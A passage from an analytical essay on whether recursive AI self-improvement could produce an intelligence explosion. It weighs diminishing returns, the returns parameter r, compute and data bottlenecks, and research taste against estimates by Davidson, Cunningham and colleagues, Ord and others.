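Simple statistical rules don't make the argument succeed, because their results depend on when one starts counting. Laplace's rule of succession can be applied by treating each year as a trial. Sixty-one years without an explosion, from 1966 to 2026, then give a probability of about 14% that one will occur in the next ten. If the count begins in 2024, on the grounds that earlier AI could do little useful research, three years without one give 71%. Neither figure deserves much trust, and the rule doesn't determine which starting year is right.

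El Louadi presents two charts as further evidence. One shows AI progress from 2012 to 2025 as a smooth line with no sign of acceleration. He derived the line by combining the growth of computing power with a standard formula that relates computing power to performance, so it would have stayed smooth even if AI had begun to improve itself. The other chart compares rising research spending with annual gains on the MMLU exam, which fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. A model that scores 90% can gain at most 10 more points, so gains on any such exam must eventually shrink, even if the underlying ability keeps growing.

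El Louadi wrote a year before METR reported that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, probably mostly because of AI. If that is even nearly right, doubters can no longer cite the absence of visible feedback as evidence against claim 1. They can still cite it against claims 3 and 4, but a doubling is more likely if those claims will come true than if they won't. If a forecaster gave claim 3 a 20% probability by 2035, and thinks such a doubling by 2026 was twice as likely if the claim is true, she should raise her estimate to 33%. If she thinks AI would probably have doubled the pace in either case, she should hardly change it.

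The argument from absence could become much stronger. Suppose AI does all of the research at a leading company from 2030, and a forecaster then gives claim 4 a probability of 40%. She also thinks that if an explosion were coming, there would be an 80% chance of seeing it within three years. If 2033 arrives without one, her probability should fall to about 12%. Those three years would be stronger evidence than the sixty years since Good's prediction, because the kind of machine he imagined would finally have existed.

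## Do diminishing returns stop the feedback?

Even if nothing makes an intelligence explosion impossible, the feedback between AI and AI research may be too weak to cause one. If the easy discoveries come first, as Chollet argued, each new generation of AI might need all of its extra ability just to maintain the same pace of progress. A forecaster can calculate how quickly new ideas would have to become harder to find for this argument to succeed.

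### A model of the feedback

Economists usually start from a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A stand for capability, which versions for AI often measure by how efficiently software uses chips. If A doubles, the same chips do twice as much work. Let L stand for research labour. Then

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × L^λ

where dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is that speed in percentage terms:

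growth rate of A = L^λ / A^β.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers help. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. In practice, researchers duplicate some of one another's work. With a λ of 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.52 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a β of 0.4, each time A doubles, the same researchers can achieve only 76% of the previous growth rate.

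Now suppose that AI does all of the research, as in claim 2, and that the number of chips stays the same. When A doubles, those chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. Putting A in place of L gives

growth rate of A = A^λ / A^β = A^(λ−β).

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress accelerates without outside help. If β is larger, progress slows. Economists often state the condition using the *returns parameter*, r = λ/β, which must be greater than 1 for progress to accelerate. Roughly, r is the number of times A doubles when research effort doubles.

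Two invented cases show what happens each time A doubles:

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns parameter r | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Twice as many AI researchers multiply the growth rate by | 1.52 | 1.32 |
| Harder ideas multiply it by | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Both together multiply it by | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| The next doubling takes, compared with the last | 0.87 times as long | 1.15 times as long |
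| Time for ten doublings, if the first takes a year | 5.8 years | 20.2 years |

If r is 1.5, the doublings get shorter so quickly that A would become infinite after 7.7 years. No real system will do that, so the model must stop being accurate before then.

If the first doubling takes a year, then even with an r of 1.5 a thousandfold gain takes almost six years, which is slow for an intelligence explosion. If the first doubling takes three months, the same gain takes about a year and a half. Claim 4 therefore depends on the starting speed as well as on r. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from another model, in which more productive research can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying. In that model, self-amplification can also begin before anyone notices an acceleration.

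Ord points out that a model of this kind describes an explosion of labour rather than intelligence. If A rises a thousandfold, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many AI researchers, but each is no more intelligent than before. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, because the laboratory could also use its researchers to make AI more intelligent.

### What falling research productivity shows

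In the accelerating case, twice as many researchers work for 0.87 times as long, so each doubling of A takes 1.74 times as much labour as the one before. In the slowing case it takes 2.3 times as much, so ideas get harder to find in both cases. The feedback sustains itself as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much labour as the last, because each doubling also doubles the number of researchers.

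Evidence that ideas get harder to find doesn't settle whether diminishing returns stop the feedback, though skeptics often cite it as if it did. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, provides the best-known evidence. It found research productivity falling sharply across a broad range of industries, products and firms. Its leading example is Moore's law, the doubling of the density of computer chips every two years. Keeping it going takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

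That still implies a high r. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times, while the number of researchers doubled a little more than four times. When both grow steadily, r is the ratio of their growth rates, which here is about 5. Denser chips did not do the research, so labour grew far more slowly than density, and chips did not cause an explosion.

AI research may not have an r of 5 too. Chip makers also spent much more on equipment, which a count of researchers leaves out, and twice the density may not be worth twice the labour. But the example shows that research can get 18 times harder and still yield enough to sustain the feedback, if the product supplies the labour.

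The economist Matt Clancy finds considerable agreement about the basic data, despite intense debate over what they mean. His *Are ideas getting harder to find?* reports that, measured in a particular way, constant research effort doesn't produce constant progress. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* argues that economic growth is slow because markets have become worse at turning discoveries into productivity, while researchers still make valuable discoveries at the old rate. If so, statistics on the whole economy exaggerate β for AI research, since a laboratory can use a better algorithm without first selling it. This explanation works less well for Moore's law, because Bloom and his colleagues measured the technology itself.

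### Estimates for AI research

In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated the returns to software research by comparing how fast software had improved with how fast research inputs had grown. They found that ideas get harder to find, so progress would slow if the number of researchers stayed fixed. They then asked what would happen if AI supplied the researchers.

Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulated the result in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*. Their simulations begin when AI can do all of AI research, hold the number of chips constant, and start r anywhere from about 0.4 to 3.6. They give a 57% chance that at least three years of AI progress would then happen in one year, and an 18% chance that at least ten years would. Davidson and Houlden say that nobody should trust the exact numbers. The historical data settle so little that the range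 for r runs from well below 1 to well above it.

These percentages assume that claim 2 is true. If a forecaster thinks AI has a 50% chance of taking over all AI research by 2035, the simulations imply about a 28% chance that this route leads to at least three years of progress in a single year, and about a 9% chance that it leads to at least ten years of progress in a single year.

A group of economists led by Tom Cunningham of METR instead asks whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself now, while people still do much of the work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which better algorithms produce a more capable model, which adds to the laboratory's research effort, which produces better algorithms. The loop sustains itself if each improvement leads to another at least as large in percentage terms.

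They measure capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. According to the estimates they use, algorithms became about three times as efficient each year while research inputs also roughly tripled, so r is about 1. They calculate from the historical relation between computing power and the index that making algorithms 10% more efficient adds about 0.6 points. If each point raised research effort by 15%, those 0.6 points would raise it by almost 10%. With an r of 1, that extra effort would eventually make algorithms about another 10% more efficient. The threshold is therefore about 15% more research effort per point.

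To see how close Anthropic was to the threshold, they compared two of its models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff later said that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, a little over half of what the threshold requires. Reaching it would have taken at least a ninefold gain.

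Feedback below the threshold still speeds up progress. At 9% per point, a 10% gain in efficiency would lead to another of about 5.5%, then about 3%, and so on, for a total of about 24%. The loop would more than double the effect of the original improvement before dying out.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and the result depends heavily on it. Ryan Greenblatt guessed that the true figure for Anthropic's Mythos was about 1.55. Thomas Kwa, in a piece listed among METR's *Notes*, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. Under standard economic assumptions, he calculated, coding agents alone make individual researchers there more than twice as productive. Putting each figure into the same formula gives:

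| Gain in productivity over 16 points | Extra effort per point | The feedback would have to be |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 times (Greenblatt's guess) | 2.8% | 5.6 times as strong |
| 2 times (Kwa's lower bound) | 4.4% | 3.6 times as strong |
| 4 times (Anthropic's staff) | 9% | 1.8 times as strong |

All three figures describe how much faster people work. Labour is only one input to research, so total research effort probably rose by less, which would make the true gap wider. The survey was also about Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

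Other values in the formula are uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues mention a 2026 estimate that algorithms are becoming ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. That would raise r to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7% per point, which only the fourfold figure would pass, of the two figures. But research inputs may also have grown faster than they assume, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI grew a hundredfold in six months. If total research inputs grew fivefold a year while algorithms still improved threefold, r would be only about 0.7.

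An average over 16 points also hides any recent change in the return per point. Suppose the first eight points made staff only 1.1 times as productive, and the next eight raised that to four times. Each of the last eight would then have added about 17%, enough to pass the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say that the return per point has probably been rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

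Naam estimates that the feedback must become five to ten times as strong, which is what the formula gives if AI has made research between about 1.3 and 1.6 times as productive. Anthropic's own productivity figure implies a factor of 1.8. Naam puts much more weight than Anthropic's staff do on how often AI still fails at real research tasks, so a low productivity figure would fit his reading of the evidence. On this comparison, he disagrees with Cunningham and colleagues mostly about how useful AI is today, and measurements could narrow that disagreement within a year or two.

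The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated, but find that each further unit of progress costs more than the last. They also estimate a growth model and conclude from it that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which they think makes an intelligence explosion less likely. Their finding is good evidence that β is above zero. It would count much more strongly against claim 3 if it showed that each doubling takes more than twice as much research labour as the one before. Past spending also paid for research done mostly by people, at a time when better AI added little research labour.

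So these estimates conflict less than they seem to. Eth and Davidson ask what would happen after claim 2 comes true, when each doubling of efficiency would double the research labour. Cunningham and colleagues and Naam ask how strong the feedback is before then, and Garicano and Imas ask how many resources progress has taken. Someone could consistently believe that the feedback is far too weak to sustain itself in 2026 but would do so in 2032 if AI did all of the research by then.

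### Do copies of an AI add up?

The model assumes that AI researchers are as useful in large numbers as human ones, which may not be true. A thousand copies of one model may all try the same ideas, because they don't differ in training and experience the way people do. λ would then be lower for AI than for people, and r would fall with it.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment that suggests diminishing returns could seriously limit the feedback. METR set AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT, a task on which human volunteers compete publicly. Human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars, as if they had run out of easy improvements and could not find harder ones.

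The agents' curve comes from a single run, and the next model may find harder improvements. METR also spent more on the same model, whereas in recursive self-improvement each generation is better than the last. Still, if this pattern persists, buying more AI labour will not be enough to sustain the feedback, which will depend on how much better each model is at finding ideas.

The historical data can't show what a sudden abundance of AI researchers would do, because research staff and computing power have grown together for years. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill therefore call for experiments. A laboratory could, for example, give some teams extra researchers and others extra computing power, then compare their progress.

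There may also be more than one feedback loop. AI that makes models cheaper to run provides more AI labour, which can then help to train better models. Cunningham and colleagues show that two loops can together pass the threshold when neither would alone. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues derive a general condition for research in several sectors that help one another. An estimate that covers only one loop may therefore be too low, though the NanoGPT result suggests that the second loop is currently weak.

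### Thorstad's burden of proof

Thorstad makes the diminishing-returns argument without estimating r, and he puts the burden of proof on those who predict such extraordinary growth. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the remaining fish are warier and live deeper. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s.

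He also warns against projecting rapid growth too far ahead. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model from 1960 predicted that it would reach infinity in 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

The best reply to Thorstad starts from one of his own footnotes, where he writes that falling research productivity concerns what a *fixed* amount of research achieves, not how much research AI will supply. The drug figures therefore show that β is positive, which proponents can accept. To refute claim 3, he would also need to show that β is larger than λ, and neither the pond nor the drug figures show that.

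Thorstad could answer that proponents carry the burden of proof and haven't shown λ to be larger either. That is true, but it doesn't justify a credence near zero in self-sustaining feedback. Such feedback no longer looks extraordinary once the outcome depends on whether a ratio exceeds 1 and reasonable estimates fall on both sides of 1.

His argument is stronger against claim 4. He quotes proponents who imagine a machine 100 to 1,000 times as intelligent as a person. If A were a fair measure of intelligence, reaching that level would take seven to ten doublings, and r would have to stay above 1 for most of them. An estimate of r from the past few years is weak evidence of what r would be by the eighth doubling.

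The population forecast shows one way such a process can end. For most of history, more people meant more ideas, and more ideas meant enough food for still more people. The model failed when richer families began to have fewer children, so more ideas no longer led to more labour. The same link could fail in AI research if some part of it still needs people, or chips that nobody can make quickly enough. L would then stop growing in proportion to A, however large r was.

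### Explosion, lasting speed-up or fizzle

Whether r is above or below 1 does not settle whether progress will be explosive or slow. Ord explains why using the *generation time*, the time one trip around the feedback loop takes. Equations like Jones's treat improvement as continuous, but a laboratory has to train and test each model before that model can help build the next.

Ord uses an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined in 1985 that computers did all the research needed to double their own speed. If the first doubling took two years, the computers would then be twice as fast and need one year for the second, six months for the third, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

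Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, because training and testing always take that long. The computers would complete their first four doublings in three years and nine months, much as before. From then on, their speed would double every three months, a sixteenfold increase each year, but the doubling time would stop shrinking. Ord shows that growth to infinity in a finite time requires the generation time to shrink towards zero, and he thinks this is highly unlikely.

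Ord finds it quite plausible that progress would begin at today's pace, accelerate as AI took over the research, settle at a much faster steady pace, and finally level off near some limit. Even a steady tenfold speed-up would bring a decade's worth of progress each year, which he already considers dangerous.

If r is below 1, the feedback eventually dies out, but that may take some time. In the slowing case from the table, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last. If A used to double once a year, and handing all of the research to AI made progress ten times as fast at first, the next doubling would take about five weeks and ten doublings would take two years. Progress would return to its old pace only after about six years, by which time A would have risen roughly a hundred-thousandfold. Claim 3 would be false throughout, and so would claim 4, since nothing would be accelerating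 after the initial jump, though that might not matter to people living through the first two years.

A fizzle could also follow a real acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI improves one part of the work much faster than another. Suppose training a model has two stages, each using half the computing power, and AI is good at improving only one. Even if AI eliminated the computing power needed for that stage, training would be only twice as efficient. The feedback might pass the threshold for a few months and then stall until AI learned to improve the other stage.

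Ord warns that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. A value of r above 1 is evidence for an explosion and a value below 1 is evidence against it, but the outcome depends on what happens at capability levels nobody has reached. The available measurements are also rough, and near the threshold, small differences in r lead to very different futures.

### How far to move

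Diminishing returns should hardly affect claims 1 and 2. A coding assistant that saves a researcher two hours still saves her two hours if her next discovery is harder than her last. The model assumes claim 2, so it can't be evidence against that claim. Harder discoveries might delay when AI can do all of the research, but discoveries were already getting harder while AI made its recent progress, so a forecast based on that progress largely accounts for this.

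The argument is a serious objection to claim 3. Suppose a forecaster has considered only Good's reasoning and gives the feedback a 60% chance of sustaining itself once AI does all the research. She then learns that ideas get harder to find in nearly every field, and that estimates of r for software range from below 1 to above it. A likelihood ratio of about one half seems reasonable for this evidence, which would lower her probability to 43%. If her 60% already took diminishing returns into account, she should not lower it for them again.

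For claim 4 the ratio should be smaller, perhaps one quarter, because r has to stay above 1 through many doublings and the first doublings have to come quickly. If she gave claim 4 a 30% chance on the same assumption, she should now give it about 10%. Both ratios are judgments, and someone who trusts the Moore's law comparison could defend ratios closer to 1. A ratio of one hundredth would need evidence that r is well below 1, which nobody has produced.

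The finding that the feedback is too weak *today* should change her forecast much less, unless she is forecasting only the next year or two. Both sides would expect weak feedback while people still do much of the research. The chance of finding the feedback below its threshold in 2026 might be 85% if claim 3 will come true by 2035, and 95% if it won't. The finding would then lower a probability of 43% only to about 40%. But if the feedback were going to sustain itself by the end of 2027, it would probably be close to the threshold already. A forecaster who gives that a 10% chance, and thinks the finding is about half as likely if it will happen as if it won't, should drop to about 5%.

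## Can compute, data or experiments hold automated research back?

Besides researchers, AI research needs computing power (compute), data, time for training runs to finish, and good judgment about what to try. Many estimates of the returns to AI research count only researchers, so they imply that a laboratory with enough AI researchers has everything it needs. If AI makes labour plentiful while one of the other inputs stays scarce, that input will limit the pace of research.

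In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl made a similar point about machines that divide a calculation among many processors. If a fraction p of a job becomes s times as fast and the rest does not change, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose a research project takes people 100 days, and AI can take over 90 days' worth of the work. If AI does its share ten times as fast as people, the project takes 19 days, which is about 5.3 times as fast. Even if AI does its share instantly, people still need ten days for the rest, so automating 90% of the work can make research at most ten times as fast.

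If people still do 10% of the work, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to 10 times, but a forecast based on that limit assumes the share stays at 10%. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates from METR's data that AI takes over about 60% of the remaining human work each time the length of task it can complete doubles. One doubling would cut the human share to 4% and raise the limit to 25 times. But this applies only if people still do the remaining tasks because those tasks are too long for AI. Approving an expensive training run might take ten minutes, and a company may still want a person to do it.

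### How well can labour replace computing power?

Researchers with more time can design better experiments and stop hopeless ones early, so they need less computing power for each discovery. Amdahl's law leaves this out because it also assumes that nothing can make up for the slow part. The *elasticity of substitution* measures how well one input can replace another. At zero, extra labour is useless without extra computing power, just as extra wheels are useless to a bicycle factory that has run out of frames. At 1 or more, enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of computing power.

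Let L be research labour and C computing power, both set to 1 today. If a company spends equal amounts on each, the standard formula is

research input = (½ L^ρ + ½ C^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ and σ is the elasticity. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With computing power fixed, research input can't rise above 2^(σ/(1−σ)). The table shows how many times larger research input becomes:

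| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |

Ten times the labour has a fairly similar effect in every row, so experience with modest increases can't show which row is right. An intelligence explosion would involve far larger increases, and their effect depends almost entirely on the elasticity. Even if two people agreed on every other fact, one who believed the elasticity was 0.5 would expect unlimited AI labour to double research input, while one who believed it was 0.91 would expect a thousandfold increase.

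Below an elasticity of 1, any acceleration must also end, because ideas keep getting harder to find after research input stops growing. In the earlier accelerating case, with a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.4, unlimited labour at an elasticity of 0.83 would make software improve eight times as fast at first. The pace would return to normal once software was about 180 times as efficient. At an elasticity of 0.5, software would improve only 1.5 times as fast at first, and the pace would return to normal once software was 2.8 times as efficient.

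Researchers at Epoch AI used an elasticity of 0.7, from Oberfield and Raval's 2014 study of labour and capital in US manufacturing, to conclude that a software explosion would soon fizzle out. Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He calculates that an elasticity of 0.7 would limit software progress to about six times today's pace. Economic estimates range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which by his calculation would give limits between 2 and 100 times today's pace.

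Davidson thinks the elasticity for AI research is higher than these estimates, which come from data where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. They also measure the effect of adding workers rather than making them smarter or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best instead of its median. Companies also reorganise in the long run to use whatever is plentiful. After talking to AI researchers, Davidson finds it implausible that the speed-up would be capped below tenfold, and he thinks the elasticity most likely lies between 0.83 and 1.

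The narrow range of the data is a reason to distrust the economic estimates, but it doesn't show that the true figure is higher. The point about smarter workers does show this, though eight guesses are a weak basis for saying how much higher. Davidson himself is cautious, giving a 10–40% chance that, despite limited computing power, a year of software improvements could have the same effect as 100,000 times as many training chips. His simulations with Thomas Houlden assume an elasticity of 1, and Forethought still concluded from them that progress averaged over a year would not be 30 times as fast without a major change in methods.

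Equal spending on labour and computing power is another generous assumption. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill guess that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research spending. The limit at an elasticity of 0.83 would then be 7.6 times rather than 32 times. Even at an elasticity of 1, where there is no limit, a thousand times the labour would produce only ten times the research input. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this divides the returns parameter r by three and puts all of their estimates of it below 1.

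### What companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity directly. They studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies responded by using far more computing power per employee, the two inputs must be good substitutes. This approach gave an elasticity of 2.58, well above 1, which implies that a shortage of computing power would not stop an explosion.

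They then replaced computing power with the number of *near-frontier experiments* a company could run, meaning experiments close in size to its largest models. This time the elasticity was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and implies that extra labour would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The same spending can give opposite answers depending on whether we measure computing power or near-frontier experiments. In a simplified case, wages stay the same, the price of computing power halves, and a company responds by using four times as much of it per employee, which is an elasticity of 2. Meanwhile, its largest model has grown to need eight times as much computing power. A near-frontier experiment therefore costs four times as much as before, and the company can run half as many per employee, which is an elasticity of 0.5.

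So the answer depends on whether researchers need experiments that grow along with the largest models, and the spending data can't show whether they do. The data include only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. This fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, so the data contain no case of a company choosing to run more of them. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used nine times as much computing power for experiments as for final training runs, though the two figures may define training differently.

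The higher estimate is fragile too. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing power differently. At 0.89 there would be a limit, though with equal spending it would be around 300 times. Both later joined Cunningham's group, which calls their findings inconclusive in its paper and suggests that companies could cheaply improve on them by asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

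In Tadepalli's model, learning the exact value of the elasticity would remove only about 2% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. This result doesn't apply to the disagreement between Epoch AI and Davidson, because the model's elasticity is between research tasks, some of which only people can do, and the model leaves out the computing power that experiments use.

### Do small experiments predict large ones?

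If an experiment a thousandth the size of the largest model reliably predicts what will work at full size, a company can run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-size test. But this gain comes only once. If AI labour keeps growing while the number of chips stays the same, the tests must keep getting smaller relative to the largest model.

Some evidence suggests that this is difficult. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago found, roughly, that the algorithmic improvements that help large models most also take the most computing power to find and confirm (*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*). Gundlach and colleagues (2025, cited by Cunningham and colleagues) estimate that better algorithms made the first stage of training 2.5 times as efficient each year for the largest models, but only 1.5 times for small ones. Over five years those rates compound to gains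 of 98 times and 7.6 times, so a team that measured progress only on small models would have seen less than a tenth of the gain.

Small tests can still be informative. If a change helps a little in a small model and more with each tenfold increase in size, researchers can extrapolate to the largest models without building them. They can't do this with a change that has no benefit until a model is very large.

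Davidson also points out that over the past decade, training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The number of near-frontier experiments the world could run therefore fell considerably, yet algorithms kept improving. If such experiments were indispensable, progress should have slowed. This is good evidence against an elasticity near zero, but we can't infer much from it about what would happen if only labour grew.

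*Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* objects to the whole approach because the elasticity formula is static, while an explosion is a feedback loop that develops over time. Better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments of a given quality, so the scarce input can grow too. Whether it grows fast enough depends, again, on how small a useful experiment can be.

### Data from the real world

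Practice problems are easy to generate for skills where software can check the answers, but other skills are harder to practise. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, argues that a shortage of data will slow an intelligence explosion. People learn to run huge computing clusters or coordinate dozens of research projects by doing it, and much of what they know has never been written down.

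Reed imagines every employee of the chip maker TSMC wearing a camera and explaining their job aloud. He thinks an AI company would first need months of such recordings, that its first attempt to use them would fail, and that small delays like these would add several years to a takeoff. Experts are already scarce. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI laboratories, told the publication that there are only so many top specialists he can hire to test whether someone can trick a model into following malicious instructions.

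Davidson replies that AI systems could have much higher *sample efficiency*, meaning that they could learn much more from the same amount of data. Human learning shows that this is possible, since a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while Waymo's self-driving cars needed vastly more. Davidson expects that AI researchers would probably find out quickly how to make learning this efficient, and a small amount of real-world data might then be enough.

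The teenager shows that efficient learning is possible, but not how soon a machine will manage it. She has also already spent sixteen years learning how objects move. Reed doubts that even very good automated researchers would help much in finding a fundamentally new method. But AI research is one of the easiest fields to collect data on, since much of it is code and the experts work for the same company. A data shortage might therefore hold AI back more in medicine or manufacturing than in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms while its other abilities lag behind.

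### Waiting and working together

Some research steps have to happen in order. Dwarkesh Patel, quoted on Noahpinion, estimates that an automated researcher could do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person, because it would work faster and never stop. A person might spend five days preparing an experiment and five days waiting for the result. An AI that works 50 times as fast would prepare it in a tenth of a day but still wait five days, so each cycle would be just under twice as fast.

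A laboratory can run many such cycles side by side, and some improvements don't require a long training run. For instance, an AI can rewrite the tools and instructions that surround an existing model. More efficient training also makes the runs themselves shorter. Ord shows that a minimum time per generation still allows growth faster than exponential, provided each generation multiplies capability by more than the last. In one of his examples, each generation adds the square of the current capability. Starting from 1, capability rises to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806, which takes a year if each generation takes three months. Nobody has evidence that AI research works like this.

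Large numbers of automated researchers must also work together usefully. In a follow-up to his September essay, Ramez Naam argued that swarms of AI agents are less effective than many people believe, according to Noahpinion's brief summary. Tadepalli similarly objects that standard growth models imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds this implausible, and the same doubt applies to a million copies of a mediocre AI.

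Agents do have advantages over students. They can exchange complete notes in seconds, and for many problems they hardly need to cooperate. If a thousand agents each try a different idea, and each idea has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of working, at least one will work 63% of the time. This works well when a test costs a few dollars, as it does for many pieces of code. But when each test requires training a large model, the company will run out of computing power long before every agent has tested its idea.

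### Research taste

*Research taste* is the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing before anyone has tried them. Cunningham and colleagues mention a lack of taste in AI as one reason human labour could remain a bottleneck, and Reed lists taste among the skills that require real-world experience. Some researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed likewise expected a stage in which AI carries out research tasks while people set the direction.

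Taste affects how much computing power each discovery takes. If one in 20 of a researcher's experiments succeeds, an AI that succeeds one time in five would make four times as many discoveries with the same chips. An AI that succeeds one time in 100 would make a fifth as many, and running more copies of it would not help. So anyone who expects AI to acquire better taste than people should also expect a higher elasticity.

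The evidence on AI's research taste is mixed. Among the studies that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Si and colleagues (2025) found that experts rated AI's research ideas highly compared with people's, while Trehan and Chopra (2026) found weaknesses in both AI's taste and its execution. Ratings also show only which ideas sound promising, while taste means recognizing which ones will work. An AI could learn to recognize them from the records of far more experiments than any person will see. That should help most with small technical choices, where results come quickly, and least with choosing a research direction, which may take years to prove right or wrong.

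### When can companies work around a bottleneck?

Proponents reply to all of these limits that as AI labour becomes plentiful, whatever remains scarce becomes more valuable, so companies gain more by finding a way around it. A company that needs chips for experiments can take them from its customers. One researcher told Field and colleagues that $100,000 of computing power might replace $1 million in researchers' salaries. Another expected that once people became the bottleneck, "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means". Davidson adds in his Forethought note that only one way around the limits has to work, whether smaller experiments, better-designed ones, better tools around the model or better data.

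This reply is persuasive when companies have many cheap alternatives and can try them quickly. It is much weaker when the solution takes a long time however much anyone spends, as with new chip factories. It can also fail when the workaround needs the scarce input itself. For example, a laboratory may have to run large experiments to discover which small ones it can trust. If a law or company policy requires a person to approve each training run, a greater reward for skipping approval creates pressure to change the rule, but the delay remains until the rule changes.

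Removing one bottleneck also exposes the next, as Chollet argued. Over half a century of Moore's law, chip makers overcame one obstacle after another, and chips kept improving at about the same rate. Their success shows that workarounds can keep progress going, but not that they can speed it up.

A shortage of chips need not stop progress, though. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Even if labour could not replace computing power at all, research input could grow as fast as the supply of chips available for research.

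### Probability, speed or ceiling

Scarce computing power should change all three parts of a forecast. Suppose a forecaster has allowed for diminishing returns and gives claim 4 a 10% chance once AI does all of the research. She then considers the elasticity, bearing in mind that METR's findings at Anthropic make the lowest values harder to defend. She gives a 30% chance to values of 0.7 or less, where she thinks an explosion is 2% likely, a 40% chance to values around 0.83, where she thinks it is 6% likely, and a 30% chance to values of 0.9 or more, where she keeps her 10%. Her new probability is 6%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 0.6. Applying the same ratio to claim 3 would lower a credence of 43% to 31%. She should lower both probabilities less if her question allows the number of chips to grow. Scarce computing power should also lead her to expect slower progress and a lower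 ceiling on what software alone can achieve.

The length of training runs should mainly affect the speed of a takeoff. It makes a takeoff within days very unlikely but leaves one that lasts three years possible. A shortage of real-world data also affects speed, and should lower the probability of claim 4 somewhat if the question requires superhuman ability in fields such as medicine. Poor coordination reduces what extra researchers achieve, but λ already measures this, so a forecaster who has used a low λ should make no further adjustment for it.

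If AI lacks research taste, a forecaster should lower her probability that claim 2 comes true by any given year. She should not lower her probability of claim 3 *given* claim 2, because an AI that does all of the research without people must already have enough taste to do it. The same reasoning applies to the Amdahl's law argument about tasks that still need people.

Forecasters should also avoid multiplying together separate discounts for each limit, because the limits overlap. If scarce computing power already holds progress to six times its present pace, a minimum training time that would hold it to ten times on its own makes no difference.

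## What do measurements inside the laboratories show?

The arguments about returns and bottlenecks depend on facts that only the AI companies have, such as how much computing power their experiments use and how good their unreleased models are. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, Anthropic shared many of these facts with METR, which published its assessment on 5 November. OpenAI and Google have also released figures, which seem at first to support the opposite conclusion.
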